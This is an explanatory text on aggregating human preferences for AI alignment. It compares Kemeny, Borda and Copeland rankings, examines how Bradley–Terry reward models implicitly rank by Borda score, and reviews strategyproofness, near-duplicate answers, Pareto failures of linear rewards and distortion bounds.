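The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from the people's rankings. Here, that ranking is blue > red > green. For strict rankings, the rule picks the same ranking whether a reversed pair counts as 1, as it does here, or 2, as in the Kemeny distance.

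The two methods order the last two systems differently. Blue > green > red is closer to the collective ranking than red > green > blue is (1 reversed pair against 2), but its average distance from the five people is larger (1.8 against 1.2). All five people prefer red to green, so reversing that pair adds 5 to the total distance from the five people. Only three of the five prefer blue to red, so reversing that pair adds 3 − 2 = 1. The distance from the collective ranking counts both reversals equally.

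The average is therefore the better measure of how much people disagree with a system. The distance from the collective ranking is useful when a group has agreed on a voting procedure and wants to know whether the system follows the result. The triangle inequality implies that a system's distance from the Kemeny ranking is at most the system's average distance from the people plus the Kemeny ranking's average distance from them. The Kemeny ranking's average is never larger than the system's, so the distance between the two rankings is at most twice the system's average.

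An average distance can hide how unevenly disagreement is spread across people. The Kemeny ranking matches three people's rankings exactly and reverses two pairs for each of the others, while red > blue > green reverses one pair for everyone. An analyst can also report the largest individual distance, but this requires several comparisons from each person. The average requires only the share of people who prefer each option in each pair, so the analyst can estimate it even if each person compares one randomly chosen pair.

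### When no ranking fits the group well

Suppose three people rank three options as abc, bca and cab. Majorities of two to one prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, so every ranking goes against at least one majority. A ranking that goes against one majority disagrees with two people on that pair and with one person on each of the other two pairs, for a total of 4 disagreements. A ranking that goes against two majorities has 5. The best possible AI system therefore disagrees with 4 of the group's 9 pairwise judgments, and the worst disagrees with 5.

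Now suppose all three people rank abc and a system ranks acb. The system's total distance is 3, but it could have been 0 by ranking abc. This system still looks better by raw total than the best possible system for the first group.

The excess over the smallest possible total corrects this. It is 3 for the system that ranks acb, and 0 for the best systems in the first group. The analyst should also report the largest possible excess. In the first group it is only 1, so a system that ranks the options at random would do almost as well as the best one.

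The excess also avoids a problem with ties. The rankings abc, bca and cab all have a total of 4, so each is a Kemeny ranking. A system that ranks abc has an excess of 0 however the analyst breaks the tie, but its distance from the collective ranking is 0 if the analyst picks abc and 2 if the analyst picks either of the others.

### What the Kemeny rule guarantees

A system that matches a collective ranking perfectly also shares its faults, so the choice of aggregation rule matters. The Kemeny rule, for example, violates Arrow's independence condition. Four conditions besides neutrality and the Pareto principle are relevant.

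- Anonymity: exchanging two people's rankings changes nothing.
- Majority agreement: if the pairwise majorities form a ranking, that is the collective ranking.
- Consistency: if two separate groups arrive at the same ranking, so does the combined group.
- Robustness to near-duplicates: adding an option that is almost identical to an existing one doesn't change how the others rank.

The Kemeny rule is anonymous and neutral as long as it reports all tied rankings. No rule that always returns a single strict ranking can be both. Renaming a to b, b to c and c to a in the three-person cycle gives the same three rankings, held by different people, but changes every strict ranking of the options. Lederer breaks such ties with a fixed outside ranking, which favors some options over others.

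The rule meets the Pareto condition. Suppose everyone prefers x to y but a ranking puts y above x. Swapping x and y removes one disagreement with each person. For any option z between them, consider the two pairs that include z. Since nobody prefers y to x, the old order y > z > x disagrees with each person on at least one of these pairs, and the new order x > z > y disagrees on at most one. The swap therefore lowers the total number of disagreements, so the original ranking wasn't a Kemeny ranking.

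Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that the Kemeny rule is the only neutral rule that combines consistency with a form of majority agreement. Majority agreement holds because siding with the majority on every pair gives the smallest total any ranking could have. Consistency holds because the combined group's total is the sum of the two groups' totals, so a ranking that minimizes both also minimizes the sum.

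The Kemeny rule isn't robust to near-duplicates. Suppose 4 people rank abc, 4 rank bca and 5 rank cab. The Kemeny ranking is cab, with a total distance of 16, while abc and bca each have 18. If we add an option b′ that everyone places directly below b, the best ranking with c first has a total of 28, but a > b > b′ > c has 27. Adding a copy of b has moved c from first to last. The majority for b over c is the smallest of the three majorities, so overruling it originally added the least to the total, but with the copy it counts twice.

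The Kemeny ranking is also hard to compute. Ten options have about 3.6 million strict rankings, and twenty have more than 10¹⁸. A program can avoid checking them all by building the best order of each set of options from the best orders of smaller sets, which for twenty options means about a million sets. But the problem is NP-hard, even when combining only four people's rankings, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every long list.

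Some approximations take less computation. At least one of the people's rankings has a total distance no more than twice the minimum, again by the triangle inequality. Ranking the options by their share of pairwise wins gives a total at most five times the minimum. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) uses this result, which dates from 2010, in its method. If the analyst uses such an approximation as the yardstick, a system with a lower total than the approximation would have a negative excess.

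### People can distort the collective ranking

People may have a reason to lie if they know that their answers will determine the collective ranking. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can bring the result closer to their true ranking, in Kemeny distance, by reporting a different one. The Kemeny rule is strategyproof for up to three options if it breaks ties suitably.

In February 2026, Lederer proved that no strategyproof rule satisfies both anonymity and the Pareto condition when there are five or more options and an even number of people, or four options and a number of people divisible by four. A separate theorem rules out majority agreement when there are four or more options and enough people. The first proof relied on a computer search of two base cases (five options with two people, and four options with four people). A written proof of one case takes more than 20 pages, so a proof-checking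 program verified the whole theorem.

The theorem doesn't show how much someone can gain by lying. Lederer measures the gain by counting the pairs of options that the group's ranking puts in the same order as the liar's true ranking. With ten options, lying can multiply this count by at most 8 under the Minimal Compromise rule, which sorts options by the worst place anyone gives them. Under the Kemeny rule, the maximum is somewhere between 35 and 45. These are worst cases, and a liar would need to know a lot about other people's answers to achieve them.

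### Why reward learning ranks answers by Borda score

Developers of language models often pool comparisons from many people and fit one Bradley–Terry reward model to them, without explicitly choosing an aggregation rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that under ideal conditions this method ranks the answers by the Borda rule.

The Borda rule gives an option one point for every option below it in each person's ranking. In the example with colors, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. When every pair of options is compared equally often, ranking options by these points gives the same order as ranking them by how often they win.

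For the proof, fix one prompt and let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer answer y to answer z. The Borda score B(y) is the average of P(y, z) when z is drawn at random from the answers used for comparisons. Suppose the data are unlimited and the reward model can give each answer y any reward r(y). The model predicts that y beats z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

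Raising r(y) slightly changes the training loss for this pair in proportion to the predicted probability minus the actual share, P(y, z). At the best fit, these differences average out to zero for each answer, so

B(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z. This function is the same for every answer and increases with t. Since B(y) = f(r(y)), an answer with a higher Borda score than another always has a higher reward too.

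For the five people and three colors, the fitted rewards are 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. It correctly predicts how often each color is preferred on average, but not in each comparison.

A system that follows these rewards perfectly ranks red > blue > green, which is one reversed pair away from the Kemeny ranking. A system that matches the Kemeny ranking is also one reversed pair away from the Borda ranking. Both distances come from the choice of rule rather than a mistake in training, so anyone who reports how far a system is from a group's preferences has to name the rule.

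The difference between the two rankings depends on green, although nobody ranks it first. If red and blue are the only options, both rules put blue first. With all three options, the Borda score depends on how often green appears in the comparisons. If red and blue are equally common, red scores higher than blue only when green makes up more than a fifth of the answers drawn.

One point in favor of the Borda ranking is that red is nobody's last choice, while blue is last for two people. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring broadly acceptable answers over ones that divide people, and note that it is often criticized for rewarding blandness. If developers first replace the judgments on each pair with the majority's choice, they get a different rule, named after Arthur Copeland. It ranks answers by how many pairwise majorities they win. In the example, Copeland's rule gives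 the Kemeny ranking.

A trained model's answer probabilities don't directly show this ranking, because training starts from an existing model. Suppose that model gives answer 1 with probability 90% and answer 2 with probability 10%, and their rewards are 0 and 1. A typical form of training multiplies each probability by e raised to the reward, then rescales them to add up to 1. Answer 2 rises to 23%, but it is still less likely than answer 1 despite its higher reward. Recovering the ranking requires dividing each answer's probability after training by its probability before.

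A mismatch between rules can also affect evaluations. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six older language models rank one another's anonymous answers, combined these rankings with several voting rules, and compared the results with a human ranking from the website Chatbot Arena. On one set of general questions, the Kemeny rule had an average Kendall tau of 0.36, meaning about 32% of pairs were reversed. The best single model had 0.29. They say that the Kemeny rule agrees best with people, but by this measure Dodgson's rule did slightly better, at 0.37.

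Chatbot Arena fits a single Bradley–Terry model to many users' comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes this as effectively ranking by Borda score. The comparison was therefore between Kemeny rankings of the models' judgments and a Borda-like ranking of people's judgments. The human ranking was also the same for every question, although the model with the best answer can differ between questions.

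### Near-duplicate answers in training

Language models often produce several answers that differ only in wording, which can change the learned ranking. Suppose the comparisons in the example include four versions of "blue", all equally popular, and one each of "red" and "green". Red then wins 52% of its comparisons and each version of blue wins 54%, so blue overtakes red.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proposed in 2025. The developer represents answers as points in a space where similar answers lie close together, then weights each answer by the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer. The four versions of blue then split roughly the weight that one version would have, and each comparison counts in proportion to the weights of its two answers. With a small penalty on large rewards, adding a near-duplicate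 hardly changes the other answers' rewards.

If the three colors take up equal shares of the space, red comes first again. The weights stop duplicates from deciding the result, but the method still ranks by a weighted Borda score and can go against the majority. Its results also depend on how the developer measures similarity.

### Reward models that can't fit every ranking

The Borda theorem assumes that a reward model can score each answer independently. In practice, a model computes scores from features of the answers, so changing one score also changes others. As a result, a fitted model can violate even the Pareto condition. Luise Ge and co-authors proved this in 2024 for linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's features. Fitting them with Bradley–Terry or a similar loss can give a higher reward to an answer that everyone considers worse.

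*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with an example of one person and three answers. We can put numbers on the example by placing the answers at a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The person values the first feature at 0.5 and the second at 1, so the answers are worth 0.5, 0 and 0.05 to her, and she ranks a > c > b. If the reward's two weights must form a vector of length 1, the Bradley–Terry fit has weights of about 1.00 and 0.06. The rewards are then 1.00, 0 and −0.09, which puts b above c.

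The limit on length forces the model to trade off fitting one comparison against fitting another. Answer a is far from the other two, so the model improves its fit most by making a's lead larger, even though this reverses the small difference between b and c. With several people, we don't need an explicit limit. When they disagree about a comparison, a large difference in reward fits some of them very badly, which keeps the weights small.

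More flexible rewards don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, both the Pareto condition and majority agreement fail for some set of answers and people. The Pareto condition can also fail for small neural networks with bounded weights. Choosing the comparisons carefully helps more. Under suitable assumptions, linear rewards meet the Pareto condition if the differences between compared answers point equally often in every direction and have the same length, but majority agreement can still fail.

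Nasipuri and colleagues enforce both conditions directly. They let each answer's reward deviate from the linear formula by an amount called slack, and find the smallest total slack that makes the rewards agree with all unanimous judgments and with the majority judgments that remain after their method removes cycles. New answers have no slack values, so a developer would have to score them with the linear formula alone.

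A paper from October 2026 showed that the linear part with the least slack isn't always closest to people's rankings. In its example, one person ranks four answers c₃ > c₂ > c₄ > c₁. The answers have a single feature, with values of −3, −2, −1 and 60 for c₁ to c₄, so a linear reward can only rank them in increasing or decreasing order of this feature.

| Linear ranking | Total slack in the paper | Kendall tau distance from the person |
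|---|---|---|
| c₁ > c₂ > c₃ > c₄ | 3.03 | 4 |
| c₄ > c₃ > c₂ > c₁ | 4.95 | 2 |

Slack measures how far the rewards have to move, not how many pairs are in the wrong order. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each comparison that the linear part gets wrong, which produces the second ranking. Neither linear ranking matches the person's ranking exactly, and a system limited to linear rewards can't get closer to it than a distance of 2. The analyst should therefore compare the system's distance with that minimum.

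In the test of the method, each group of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. The Bradley–Terry reward reversed 17.5% of the unanimous and majority judgments, and the reward with the penalty reversed 1.4%. These figures cover the same judgments the method was fitted to, so they don't show how well it would rank new statements.

### How much welfare is lost

Another way to judge an aggregation method is by how well off its results leave people. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the method achieves. Gölz and colleagues assume that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person prefers x to y with probability σ(β[u(x) − u(y)]), where β measures how consistently people choose the option with higher utility for them.

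Suppose β is 5, and 40% of people have utilities of 1 for x and 0 for y. The other 60% have 0 for x and 0.316 for y. Each answer then wins half of the comparisons, although x has an average utility of 0.40 and y only 0.19. If we swapped x and y in everyone's utilities, the comparisons would look the same. Pooled comparisons therefore can't show which answer has the higher average utility.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. For β = 5 the exact bound is 2.53, so even the best method achieves only 39% of the highest possible average utility in the worst case. For large β, the Borda rule's distortion is at least about β and at most proportional to β².

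Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lower bound of about β/2. It trains a system to choose answers with probabilities such that no other way of choosing would win more than half of the comparisons against it. In the three-person cycle, the system gives each answer a third of the time, and in the example with colors it always answers blue.

The dispute concerns training that must keep a system close to an existing model, as developers usually require. Gölz and colleagues find that the distortion of standard reward learning can then grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the first paper, analyzes reward learning with clipped rewards, which can't exceed set limits, and defends it as a "decent utilitarian aligner". The reply concentrates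 on the mismatch between the answers in the training data and those the existing model produces. The two analyses needn't contradict each other, because clipping changes the method and the size of the mismatch depends on how developers collect their data.

Both papers measure average utility, so people's utilities need a common scale. In the model that Gölz and colleagues use, the scale comes partly from β, which is the same for everyone. A person who answers carelessly therefore looks like someone with weak preferences, and her interests count for less.

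*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) states that, without assumptions about utilities, no rule that always picks a single winner has a finite limit on its distortion. Researchers usually scale each person's utilities to sum to 1 or run from 0 to 1, but the limits on distortion then depend on the number of options, so adding a duplicate option makes them worse. The paper instead assumes that utilities are linear in a fixed set of features. Its limits depend on the number of features, which stays the same when an option is duplicated.

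Distortion also depends on where the zero of the utility scale is, because it is a ratio of utilities. In the example with β = 5, x is 2.1 times as good as y on average. Suppose we add 1 to everyone's utilities and divide by 2, so that they still lie between 0 and 1. If we also double β to 10, every choice probability stays the same. The averages become 0.70 and 0.59, so x is now only 1.2 times as good as y, while the worst-case bound rises from 2.5 to 5.
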